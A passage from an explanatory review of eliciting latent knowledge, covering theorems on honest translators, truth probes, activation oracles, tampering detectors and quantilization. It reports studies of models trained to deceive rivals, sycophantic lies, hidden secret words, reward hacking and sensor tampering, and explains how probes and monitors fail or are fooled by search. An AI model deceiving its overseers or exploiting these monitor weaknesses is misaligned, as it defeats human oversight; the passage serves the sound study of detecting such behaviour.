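5. On adversarial code, the engineer would overlook the fault and say "correct". The AI says "correct" as well, although its own model represents the fault.

The AI in step 3 has an accurate model of the code and the engineer, so the argument does not require the AI to be weak or confused. It gives the wrong answer because it is good at pursuing the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

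More training code of the same kind would not help, because step 2 would still hold. Training on some of the adversarial code would help only if someone could label it correctly. The developers could get correct labels by planting the faults themselves, but the theorem would apply again to any faults that still fooled the evaluator.

### What the theorems leave open

Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and the developers use the same set of variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. In Christiano's terms, S and S′ then have the same structure, and the intended map copies each value across. Training can still produce the wrong AI even when translation is this simple, so a shared vocabulary would not be enough to solve the problem.

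Because of this assumption, the theorems also provide little information about how hard translation is when the vocabularies differ. In that case, it isn't even clear how to define honesty. If the AI's model has no variable for "diamond", there is no most likely value for the AI to report. One could define the honest answer as the one c gives, but would first have to say what makes c the right map.

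The definition of honesty also assumes that the AI has one model of the world and that we know which states belong to it. *two challenges for elk* describes how this could fail. To protect the diamond, an AI might keep track of what the thief believes, what a guard believes, and what another very capable AI with the same sensors would believe. In training, the states that track the other AI's beliefs might almost always match the states the AI itself relies on when it acts, so a translator could learn to read the wrong ones. It would then give wrong answers whenever the two sets of states differed, even though it would not be a human simulator, since its answers would not depend on what people can see.

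An AI might also contain many parts with their own views, and its decisions might depend on some combination of them. The post compares this to working out what the US Senate thinks by asking Joe Manchin, whose vote was often decisive when the post appeared. Asking him stops working when the balance of the Senate changes.

The second theorem covers only "indifferent" strategies. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two AIs if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. For such strategies, the proof mainly has to show that a dishonest AI is among those with the best possible score. The paper's abstract states more broadly that no strategy that depends only on the AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI. But a real training method may favour some AIs over others with the same score, for instance because their rules are simpler. If it reliably favoured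 honest ones, the theorem would not apply to it. The developers would still need evidence that the method favours honest AIs, and the training scores can't provide this.

The theorem also might not apply to a strategy that uses more than behaviour. Christiano and colleagues had already concluded that developers probably need to take a translator's internal computation into account, since many translators with the same training score will behave badly outside the training distribution. Friedl and colleagues likewise suggest giving feedback during training with interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings. Neither proposal is a solution yet.

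Finally, the second theorem shows that training *may* produce the wrong AI, but it doesn't give a probability. If developers trained 100 translators from different random starting points, they could get 100 direct translators, 100 human simulators or a mixture without contradicting the theorem.

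## Experiments on unfamiliar cases

Researchers can't settle from theory how often training finds the intended translator, so they have to test it by experiment. Most use the simplest kind of translator, a probe, which is a small classifier that reads one property off a network's activations. They train the probe on cases whose answers they know, then test it on cases of another kind.

### How a truth probe works

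To train a probe for truth, researchers collect statements that people have marked as true or false, such as "Boston is in the US". They run each statement through a language model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token (a token is a word or part of a word). In Qwen 2.5 7B, a model from Alibaba, this gives a list h of 3,584 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

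score = θ·h + b.

Here θ is the list of weights and b is a constant. The usual method, logistic regression, chooses θ and b to minimize the average of log(1 + e^(−y × score)) over the training statements, where y is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The log term is 0.05 for a true statement that scores 3, and 3.05 for one that scores −3. The method also adds a penalty for large weights. Many papers call θ a "truth direction" because we can picture it as a direction in the space of possible activations, with true statements further along it than false ones.

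Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 2.1, 0.9 and 0.3, and gives two false ones 0.5 and −1.0. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC of 0 means that every false statement outscores every true one. Those scores carry as much information as a perfect ranking, because reversing their signs would give an AUROC of 1.

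In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes use something the model has learned, since a probe with thousands of weights might find a pattern in almost anything. They trained four kinds of probe on the activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B for statements about animals, and all four reached an AUROC of 1.0. When they replaced the model's weights with random numbers and trained the probes again, the AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, so the original probes were using something the model had learned.

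### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game that separates two things a truth probe might be reading. The prompt tells a language model that an access flag is set to 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In the main version, each prompt also assigns a letter to each value, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the letters change every time so that no letter consistently matches the truth.

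| Who asks | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A researcher might fit a truth probe on the ally trials alone, because the model should be honest in those. On these trials the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so fitting a probe to either one uses the same data and produces the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. The two properties differ on every rival trial.

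It follows that the probe's two AUROCs on rival trials must sum to one:

1. Let a be the probe's AUROC for truth on rival trials. This is the chance that a random trial with bit 1 scores higher than a random trial with bit 0.
2. To grade the same probe on the prescribed answer, we need the chance that a trial with prescribed answer 1 outscores a trial with prescribed answer 0.
3. On rival trials, a prescribed answer of 1 means that the bit is 0. So this is the chance that a trial with bit 0 outscores a trial with bit 1, which is 1 − a. (A tie counts as half a win for each side.)

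The sum came to one, up to rounding error, in all 751 combinations of model and layer that Jayabahu checked. This confirms that the code works, but it gives no information about the models, because the result follows from the labels alone.

If an ally-fitted probe scores close to 0 for truth on a model that deceives rivals, the probe could have learned to read the prescribed answer. The score alone therefore doesn't show that the model has stopped representing the truth or has learned to hide it.

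### What the probes found in Gemma

The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google. During reinforcement learning, the model earned 1 point for a true answer to an ally and 1.5 for a false answer to a rival. It lost 1 point for a false answer to an ally and 2 for a true answer to a rival. After training, it answered falsely in every evaluation trial with a rival.

Jayabahu then fitted two truth probes to the activations from 1,000 games, holding back 30% of them for testing. One probe was fitted only on ally trials, and the other on both ally and rival trials. At the last layer, the ally-fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on held-out rival trials, averaged over three separately trained copies of the model. The mixed-fitted probe scored 1.000 for all three copies. Both probes used the same activations, so the secret bit was available in them even though the ally-fitted probe ranked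 the rival trials almost perfectly backwards.

The result depends on the layer. In earlier layers, the ally-fitted probe ranked the rival trials perfectly too. In one copy of the 42-layer model, its AUROC was 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27. Although the training labels were the same at every layer, the probe's scores tracked the truth in some layers and the prescribed answer in others.

The ally-fitted probe has the problem described in Friedl and colleagues' second theorem. Every training label was correct, but the labels did not determine which of two properties the probe would follow. The probe is not a human simulator, because the prescribed answer isn't what an onlooker would believe.

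### Models that did not turn the probe around

The labels don't determine whether a probe fitted on ally trials will invert on rival trials. Jayabahu trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same game twice, with different step sizes and batch sizes. The ally-fitted probe scored 0.056 on one version and 0.815 on the other.

The second version always told rivals that the bit was 1, which was false whenever the bit was 0. Its answers to rivals were therefore false on 46.5% of trials, a rate that could be mistaken for a sign that it had half learned to deceive. A version of Mistral-7B always told rivals the opposite value, and its ally-fitted probe scored 0.969. The mixed-fitted probe again scored 1.000 for both models.

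It is hard to predict from a model's behaviour whether the probe will invert. The probe inverted in every recorded model that told allies the truth at least 98% of the time and answered rivals falsely at least 99% of the time. But it also inverted, with a score of 0.015, in a Gemma model that had only been instructed to deceive and did so on about 80% of rival trials. It did not invert in a Mistral model that deceived rivals every time, where it scored 0.970, but that model played the game poorly, telling allies the truth only 53% of the time.

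### Fitting a new probe or keeping the old one

Researchers who compare several models or prompts often fit a new probe for each. Jayabahu tested how much this matters by giving Llama-3.1-8B fifteen differently worded instructions about how to treat rivals, without changing the model's weights. Jayabahu fitted a probe on ally trials under one wording and froze it, then compared it under each of the other fourteen wordings with a new probe, also fitted on ally trials.

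On rival trials, the frozen probe had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 across the wordings. The refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which on their own would suggest that some wordings changed how the model represents the truth. For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same rival trials. More testing on ally trials would not have revealed this difference, because both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly.

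Freezing a probe is not always better than fitting a new one. In a harder version of the game, the model has to work out the bit. The prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. Mixed-fitted probes frozen from the original game fell to 0.282 on a reward-trained Gemma model playing this version, while new probes reached 1.000.

### Limits of the secret-bit experiment

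The mixed-fitted probe was trained with correct labels for rival trials, but it also had about twice as many training examples as the ally-fitted probe. Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal numbers of examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. Mixed fitting also requires known cases of deception, which people may not have if they monitor an AI that nobody has caught deceiving.

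In the main experiment, the prompt states the secret bit, so a probe could score 1.000 by reading a copy of the bit that the model carried along, without the model having anything like a belief about it. The harder version of the game, in which the model must infer the bit, partly addresses this worry. In an instructed Gemma model, the mixed-fitted probe could not find the inferred bit in the first 16 layers but found it perfectly in later ones, whereas a probe could read a stated bit by layer 4. However, three attempts to train a model by reinforcement learning to deceive only rivals about an inferred bit failed, so nobody has reproduced the contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 in that setting.

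The game also has one-token answers and a single kind of secret. Jayabahu claims only that a score below chance is not enough to show that a model no longer represents the truth, not that aliasing caused the failures other researchers have reported.

### From one task to another

A probe can also fail just because the questions change, without any deception. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a language model's answer was correct. They used three models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and seven sets of questions covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic.

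Probes trained on one of three sets of general-knowledge questions also worked on the other two, but probes mostly failed to transfer between different subjects, such as trivia and mathematics. Probes trained on six sets also did much worse on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself. A more complicated probe, with 16 small networks and a mechanism for choosing among them, did no better than a linear one.

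Azizian and colleagues calculated how many wrong answers someone would accept by relying on such a probe in a new subject. Their target was for the probe to classify no more than 30% of the model's wrong answers as correct. The average was 34%, and in a fifth of the tests the figure was about 69% or more. Setting a stricter threshold with a method designed for multiple tasks lowered the average to 9%, but it also reduced the share of correct answers classified as correct from 52% to 24%.

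Others have had more success with the same Qwen model. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a detector of wrong answers that its developers trained on one of four datasets at a time and tested on the others. They fixed the layer in advance so the test data could not influence the choice. Most AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88 when the detector had only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when it also had the answer. The detector, layer and datasets all differed from those of Azizian and colleagues, so we can't tell which of these explains the better results.

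The results from questions alone also suggest caution, because a question is neither true nor false. A detector given only the question must be relying on something correlated with errors, perhaps the question's difficulty or unfamiliarity. Such a detector can be useful in many subjects without detecting whether any answer is true.

Bao and colleagues report the most encouraging results for truth probes. They trained probes on simple affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions, for example with "is not" in place of "is". On Llama-2-7B, the probes failed for all six topics. They succeeded for four topics on Llama-3.1-8B, and for all six on the most capable model in the study, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This suggests that some earlier failures were due to weak models, not the method.

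Probes that Bao and colleagues trained on simple statements also generalized to statements joined by "and" or "or", exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and trivia. On MMLU, they generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. But Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success for negation and the joined statements, and a probe at 0.55 would be of little use to the vault's owner.

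The paper's practical test better shows how useful the probes are. Llama-3.1-8B answered trivia questions, and 55.3% of its answers were right. A probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, of which 64.1% were right. It follows that the probe accepted about 93% of the right answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones.

### Different kinds of lies

Probes have done very well on some kinds of deception. According to Jayabahu, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on pairs of instructions, one asking for honesty and one for deception. On strategic deception that was not in the training data, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. This is strong evidence that probes can carry over to realistic cases, but it is less clear what they detect. The model's replies in the training data were true facts rather than lies, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues noted that their probe partly depends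 on whether the scenario relates to deception.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested Llama-3.3-70B on a wider range of cases. They used five types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. A probe trained on one of these worked well on the others, and on most existing tests of honesty. Two further kinds of lying were much harder to detect:

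- **Sycophantic lies.** The researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again on behalf of a user who claimed to be an expert and to favour a certain answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer.
- **Expectation-inverted lies.** The researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so a true statement counts as the lie.

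Probes trained on ordinary statements had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both kinds. The results on the second kind show that these probes had learned to track neither literal truth nor whether the model was doing what the user expected, which can't be distinguished on ordinary statements. A probe that tracked literal truth would have scored close to 0, because the labels are reversed relative to literal truth, and one that tracked whether the model was doing what the user expected would have scored close to 1.

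A model's training also affects whether a probe will carry over to unfamiliar cases. Developers first train language models to predict text, then train them further to be helpful in conversation. Ying and colleagues took probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 in the version of Llama-70B without the further training and 0.62 in the conversational version. So how well a probe works on one version of a model is not a reliable guide to how well it will work on the next, even if the subject and the kind of lie stay the same.

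### Statements that are neither true nor false

If every training statement is either true or false, then "true" and "not false" apply to the same statements in the training set. But "not false" also applies to statements about things the model has never encountered, while "true" does not. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, invented cities, medicines and words to produce such statements, including "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

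The experiments covered 16 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The ordinary true-or-false probes could all abstain when a statement didn't clearly fit either category, but they still often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false. Probes trained to recognise "neither" as a third category did substantially better. The directions these probes learned for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, whereas they would be if both lay on one scale.

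Made-up names are unusual strings of letters, so a probe for "neither" could be detecting the unusual strings rather than a lack of knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say their results still need checking on more natural examples, such as facts that depend on context.

### A failed search or nothing to find

If a probe trained on trivia fails on mathematics, its direction is not a general truth direction. The model may still have one, because training on trivia may have picked a direction that works only for trivia. Ying and colleagues make this argument against earlier papers that took failed transfer as evidence that models represent several separate kinds of truth. The secret-bit experiment illustrates their point clearly, since testing only the ally-fitted probe would have missed a direction that ranked the rival trials perfectly.

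Ying and colleagues trained one probe on examples of all their types of truth and lying. It performed about as well on each type as the best specialised probe, so at least one direction works for all of them. After removing several such general directions from the activations, they still found directions that worked for a single type and were nearly useless for the others. They conclude that general and type-specific directions both exist.

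But a probe that works on every type in its training set could be a combination of several specialised probes, in which case it might not work on a new type. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe made by adding together the weights of seven separately trained probes performed about as well as one probe trained on all seven tasks. Ying and colleagues accept that their general directions may be combinations of this sort.

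Azizian and colleagues ran a better test by leaving one task out of training completely, and their probes did poorly on that task. Six tasks may have been too few. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on more than 40 datasets worked well on new tasks, but they warn that new kinds of deception may escape even a detector with very broad training.

The papers also disagree about how to compare two probes. Azizian and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the probes' directions, which accounted for 35% of the variation in how well probes carried over. Ying and colleagues used a weighted version that accounted for 98% of the variation in their own data:

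(θ₁ᵀΣθ₂) / √(θ₁ᵀΣθ₁ × θ₂ᵀΣθ₂).

Here Σ describes how the activations on the test statements vary together, so the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those statements. This makes the close fit less surprising. If θ₂ comes from a probe trained on the test subject, that probe is nearly always right there, and another probe whose scores closely match it must do well too. Nobody can use the measure to predict failure in advance, because calculating it requires labelled examples from the unfamiliar subject.

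Sometimes the information itself may be missing. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, checked for this by training and testing their probes on the same kind of altered statement, so that a low score would not be a failure of transfer. They added typing errors and stray punctuation, translated the statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They measured the unfamiliarity of the altered statements by their perplexity, which is high when a model predicts the words poorly.

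On simple true-or-false statements, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the text became less familiar. The same happened on three other datasets and across ten models. Larger model size didn't prevent the drop. On the paper's standardised scale, the slope was −1.53 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the paper gives slopes of both −1.76 and −0.53 for what appears to be the same model, probe and exam questions.

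Two results don't fit the simple explanation that probes fail because the text is unfamiliar. Translation lowered the AUROC sharply without raising the perplexity. Negation did no harm, although earlier researchers had found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Haller and colleagues conclude that those earlier failures came from the trained probes, not from what the model represents, which agrees with the argument about a failed search. With typing errors and translation, a better search among the same activations might not help.

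A general direction is useful to someone who has to rely on a probe only if they can find it. The successful searches used labelled examples of the unfamiliar cases, and the vault's owner has no labelled examples of thefts that nobody noticed.

### Translators that answer in sentences

Activation oracles are language models that take in another model's activations. They can attempt any question, whereas a probe answers only the one it was trained on, so researchers can test oracles on questions quite unlike those in training. The training set in *Activation Oracles* had about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions that the other model had received, such as what tone to use. Others were yes-or-no questions based on seven classification tasks, including whether a statement was true. In the rest, the oracle had to produce up to 20 tokens of the text that came just before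 or after the activations.

In these tests, the oracle had to report information that was not in the text. In one, researchers had fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. In another, a version of Llama-3.3-70B followed encoded instructions that it had learned not to reveal. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

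A third test used models fine-tuned on the biographies of 100 invented people. The prompt contained only a person's name, and the oracle had to state facts such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. An untrained model scored about 5%. Nobody knows how high a perfect oracle would score, because the fine-tuned models often failed to answer the same questions in yes-or-no form.

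These scores show that the oracles learned something that applies beyond their training questions. They were still wrong more often than right on two of the three tests, and they answered whether or not they had good grounds to.

A shortcut that researchers call text inversion can also make an oracle look better than it is. Activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them, so an oracle can reconstruct the text and answer from that, as anyone who had read it could. This resembles what a human simulator does.

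In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to train oracles that rely less on this shortcut. They split passages of a model's written reasoning in two. For each passage, another language model wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the first part's text but might be answerable from its activations. They also used activations from more layers and trained on text the model itself had written.

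These changes raised the oracle's score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale adjusted for guessing. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310, the largest single gain. Bauer and colleagues call the capability gains marginal, although the answers became more specific and followed instructions better. The improved oracles still often invent details. Further training on narrow tasks consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

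Some apparent failures came from how the answers were scored. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, but its AUROC was 0.83. It nearly always answered "no", but it tended to give "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct.

Sampling an oracle's answer several times can help filter out guesses. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each secret-word question and kept only cases where at least eight agreed. This filter raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases.

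*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence on the same kind of task, using four oracles. When the oracle had to write its own answer, agreement among 20 samples gave the most accurate estimate, after tuning on five secret words the researchers already knew. When the researchers could list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one worked better.

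Agreement between samples is good at catching guesses, because guesses vary. It helps less with an oracle that has learned to read the wrong property, because that oracle would give the same wrong answer each time. Tuning the estimate on known words doesn't remove this risk, since the right and wrong properties may not differ on those words.

Newer methods depend less on answers supplied by people. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) describes two of them, cycle-consistent activation oracles and Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which both reward text that is good enough to rebuild the activation. Bauer and colleagues expect the autoencoders to become a better basis for training oracles than predicting nearby text. But cycle-consistent oracles first learn from question-and-answer examples, and the autoencoders first learn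 from descriptions that another model wrote. A description with a false detail may also be good enough to earn the reward.

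## Cases selected because the translator approves of them

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the unfamiliar cases without checking how the probe would score them. Once people rely on a translator, its outputs can affect which cases it is used on.

A case can fall outside the training distribution in three ways. First, the world may change. A power cut, for example, might leave the vault darker than in any training video. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues note in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. Second, someone may arrange the case to mislead, as a thief does by using a photograph of the diamond. Third, a system may search through many plans for one that the translator rates well, without anyone intending to deceive.

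A power cut could produce a case in the disagreement region R, where the translator's answer differs from the true one, but only by chance. The thief aims for R, because the theft goes unnoticed only if the translator still reports the diamond as safe after it is gone. A search also selects for R, because it discards the plans that the translator rates as bad, and any bad plan that remains is one the translator has rated incorrectly.

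### How the risk depends on the task

Suppose an AI draws plans at random until one passes the translator's check. Let g be the share of plans that are truly good and pass, and f the share that only look good and pass. On each draw, the AI accepts a false plan with probability f, accepts a good one with probability g, and otherwise draws again. The chance that the accepted plan is false is

f + (1 − f − g)f + (1 − f − g)²f + … = f/(f + g).

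If f is 10⁻⁶, the result depends on how rare good plans are:

| Share of good plans, g | Average number of draws | Chance that the accepted plan is false |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 100 | 0.01% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9,900 | 1% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 500,000 | 50% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 990,000 | 99% |

The translator is the same in every row, and it wrongly approves one plan in a million. A tester who checked 10,000 random plans would have a 99% chance of finding no false approvals. To bring the risk in the last row down to 1%, the developers would need to reduce f to about 10⁻¹⁰. By the rule of three, they would have to check about 30 billion random plans without finding a false approval to confirm this.

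Many systems take the plan with the highest score instead of the first one that passes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that this is the best strategy if the scores are perfect, but that it can fail if they are a poor approximation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example, in which a model can produce three outputs:

| Output | How often | True quality | Score |
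|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Over the model's ordinary outputs, the score has a correlation of about 0.88 with quality, but the worst output has the highest score. If we sample several outputs and keep the top-scoring one, its average quality rises from 0.74 with one sample to 0.84 with five, because good outputs score higher than mediocre ones. With 100 samples, it falls to 0.47, because there is an 87% chance that at least one of them is bad.

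### A robot with a faulty simulator

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2023 that found the same rise and fall in language models, and looks for it in a simulated robot arm. At each step, a model proposes N short sequences of movements. A verifier simulates each one and scores it for progress and safety, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. The verifier does the job of a translator, except that the researchers put the errors into it themselves. One kind was random noise, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, in the predicted positions of objects.

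To isolate the effect of searching more widely, they took a fixed set of decisions with 75 candidates each and let the verifier choose among the first N, excluding any it predicted to be unsafe. It chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when N was 5 and in 161 when N was 75. Filtering by the verifier's own predictions can't remove these choices, because the verifier predicted that all of them were safe.

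Selection still helped on average. Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of error, the robot completed 43.8% of attempts safely without selection and 47.0% when it used faulty verifiers to choose from 75 candidates. An accurate verifier raised this to 49.8%. The share of attempts with a safety violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the faulty verifiers and to 4.5% with the accurate one.

The losses were in particular tasks, such as handing over a soda, where the robot's success rate fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues picked this task because it showed the effect strongly, and each figure comes from only ten attempts. They also tried choosing candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. With one kind of error, this raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%, but no single setting worked best for every kind.

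### Detecting tampered sensors

In the vault, a plan can look good because it interferes with the camera. A human simulator would approve any such plan that fools a person watching the video.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing whether a detector can find such plans. One turns the vault into short Python programs. A list starts with a diamond in it, and a "protector" and a "robber" each run some code. Three measurements then check the highest shine of any item in the list, the highest hardness of any item, and whether the list's printed form contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, and the protector has overwritten the code behind the other two checks, so all three measurements are positive although the diamond is gone.

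The training set has 5,000 trusted programs, which are simple enough to rule out successful tampering, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, all three measurements are positive but the diamond is missing. The detector has no labels identifying these programs. Roger and colleagues graded it by its AUROC in distinguishing real diamonds from fakes among programs whose measurements were all positive.

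The other datasets contain:

- stories about an AI that has to make a profit and may deceive its auditor;
- texts that a language model has edited according to a list of conditions;
- computer programs that may pass their tests without being correct.

The most successful method uses failed attempts at tampering. If one measurement indicates a diamond and another doesn't, something has probably interfered with one of them. Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then trained a probe on its activations to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones with inconsistent measurements. They hoped the probe would also recognise tampering that succeeded.

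The probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the vault programs and 0.86 on the stories. It beat the simplest methods on the edited texts but fell far short of a probe trained on the true answers. No method clearly beat the simplest ones at judging whether computer programs were correct. Neither of the last two datasets contains failed tampering that leaves strong evidence behind, which may be why the method did worse on them.

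Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, reran the same method and got 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on the stories. They suspect the improvement came from chance differences in training the underlying model, and they warn against comparing the two sets of results directly.

Their own method, ACE, trains two classifiers to agree on the trusted examples but disagree on some of the untrusted ones. On the vault programs, it came within 0.01 of the best AUROC without using any measurements from the untrusted set, so it could be useful against an AI that never botches its tampering. But the developers must assume a minimum rate of disagreement between the classifiers. Daniels and colleagues assumed 10%, about the true share of fakes in these datasets. In their tests on other data, ACE did poorly when the assumed minimum was higher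 than the true rate, and an owner would not know how rare tampering is.

Another approach is to flag any input that a model processes unusually, without specifying what tampering looks like. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another. They fitted detectors to easy questions with the first set of names, then tested whether the detectors flagged the faulty rule on harder questions. One detector, which could also use unlabelled test questions, had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked for every model and task. Using many names instead of two made detection harder on most tasks, so detectors in the simpler version had probably relied on the names.

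*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that signs of a model exploiting a flawed score often appear in its activations before they appear in its final output. The experiments used only one benchmark for this behaviour.

Good scores on fixed examples don't show how a detector will perform against a search. Suppose a detector approves every good plan and catches 99% of the false ones, reducing f from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸. In the hardest task in the table, the accepted plan would still be false half the time, because the AI keeps drawing until it finds either a good plan or a fake that the detector misses. Roger and colleagues did not test their detectors against this kind of search. Internal monitors can also degrade when a model is trained against them.

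### Asking about plans without choosing them

One way to reduce selection is to use an AI that answers questions about plans but does not choose them. If the owner asks about one random plan, the chance of a false approval is one in a million. If the owner asks about 100, the chance of at least one false approval is at most one in 10,000.

The risk is low mainly because the translator rejects nearly everything. A plan it approves still has an f/(f + g) chance of being false, which is 99% in the hardest task. People who keep revising a plan until the translator approves it are also searching, though they will try far fewer plans than a computer would. Plans that people write and understand may contain fewer disguised failures, which would lower f.

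This restriction doesn't stop a thief from arranging a misleading case. Christiano and colleagues also doubt that everyone would accept the restriction. If searching for plans that nobody understands turns out to be a very effective way to use powerful AI, people will have strong incentives to build systems that do it.

### Choosing at random from the best plans

Another option is to limit how strongly the search can favour any plan. The search starts with a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those people would make. It ranks them by the translator's rating and chooses at random from the best-rated fraction q, in proportion to how common each plan is. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called this quantilization.

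Let P(R) be the chance that an ordinary plan is in the disagreement region. The best-rated fraction has a total probability of q, and the part of R inside it can't have a probability greater than P(R). So

chance of choosing a plan in R ≤ P(R)/q.

This is the earlier bound for a new distribution, with B equal to 1/q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces Taylor's results, gives the same factor for expected costs of any kind. Choosing from the top tenth has at most 10 times the expected cost of following the ordinary distribution, and choosing from the top hundredth has at most 100 times. Quantilization is also optimal among strategies that keep expected costs within this bound.

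Suppose that P(R) is 10⁻⁶ and q is 1/100. The chance of choosing a plan in R is then at most one in 10,000. If one ordinary plan in 100 is good, nearly every plan in the top hundredth will be good, so the limit barely reduces performance. But if only one in 100 million is good, the chance of choosing a good plan is at most one in a million. On the hardest tasks, then, quantilization is safe only because it almost always fails to find a solution. To have a reasonable chance of choosing a plan that even looks successful, the designers would have to reduce q to about 10⁻⁶. That would raise the cap on the chance of choosing a plan in R to 1, which gives no protection.

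A similar cap applies to choosing the best of N random plans, since the chance that any of the N is in R is at most N × P(R). This is one reason to limit how many plans an AI can consider. An AI that draws plans until one passes has no fixed N, so this cap doesn't apply to it.

The guarantee also weakens when an AI makes many choices in a row. If it chooses each of ten steps from the top tenth, it can make a particular sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it would ordinarily be. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

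P(R) also has to be small to begin with. *When to use quantilization* suggests it will be, because designers may forget to penalise some failures but should not overlook mistakes they often make themselves. This is plausible for plans that people make. But the ordinary distribution may come from a model trained to imitate people, and the model may give some probability to actions those people would never take.

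Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem about a related method, which penalises an AI for departing from such an imitation. They considered an ideal imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about how people behave. One hypothesis is that people will act as they always have until some new event occurs, and will then do whatever earns the highest score. Like "all emeralds are grue", it fits all the past data, so the imitator can't rule it out. Once a new event that is simple to describe occurs, an AI can pursue a near-maximal score while incurring only a small penalty, even if the people being imitated would never act that way. More data helps extremely slowly, because new events that are simple to describe keep occurring.

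Real imitators are not ideal in this sense. When Cohen and colleagues trained a language model with such a penalty, the result was bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks people for help when it is uncertain, but they had no practical version to test.

### Adding more sensors

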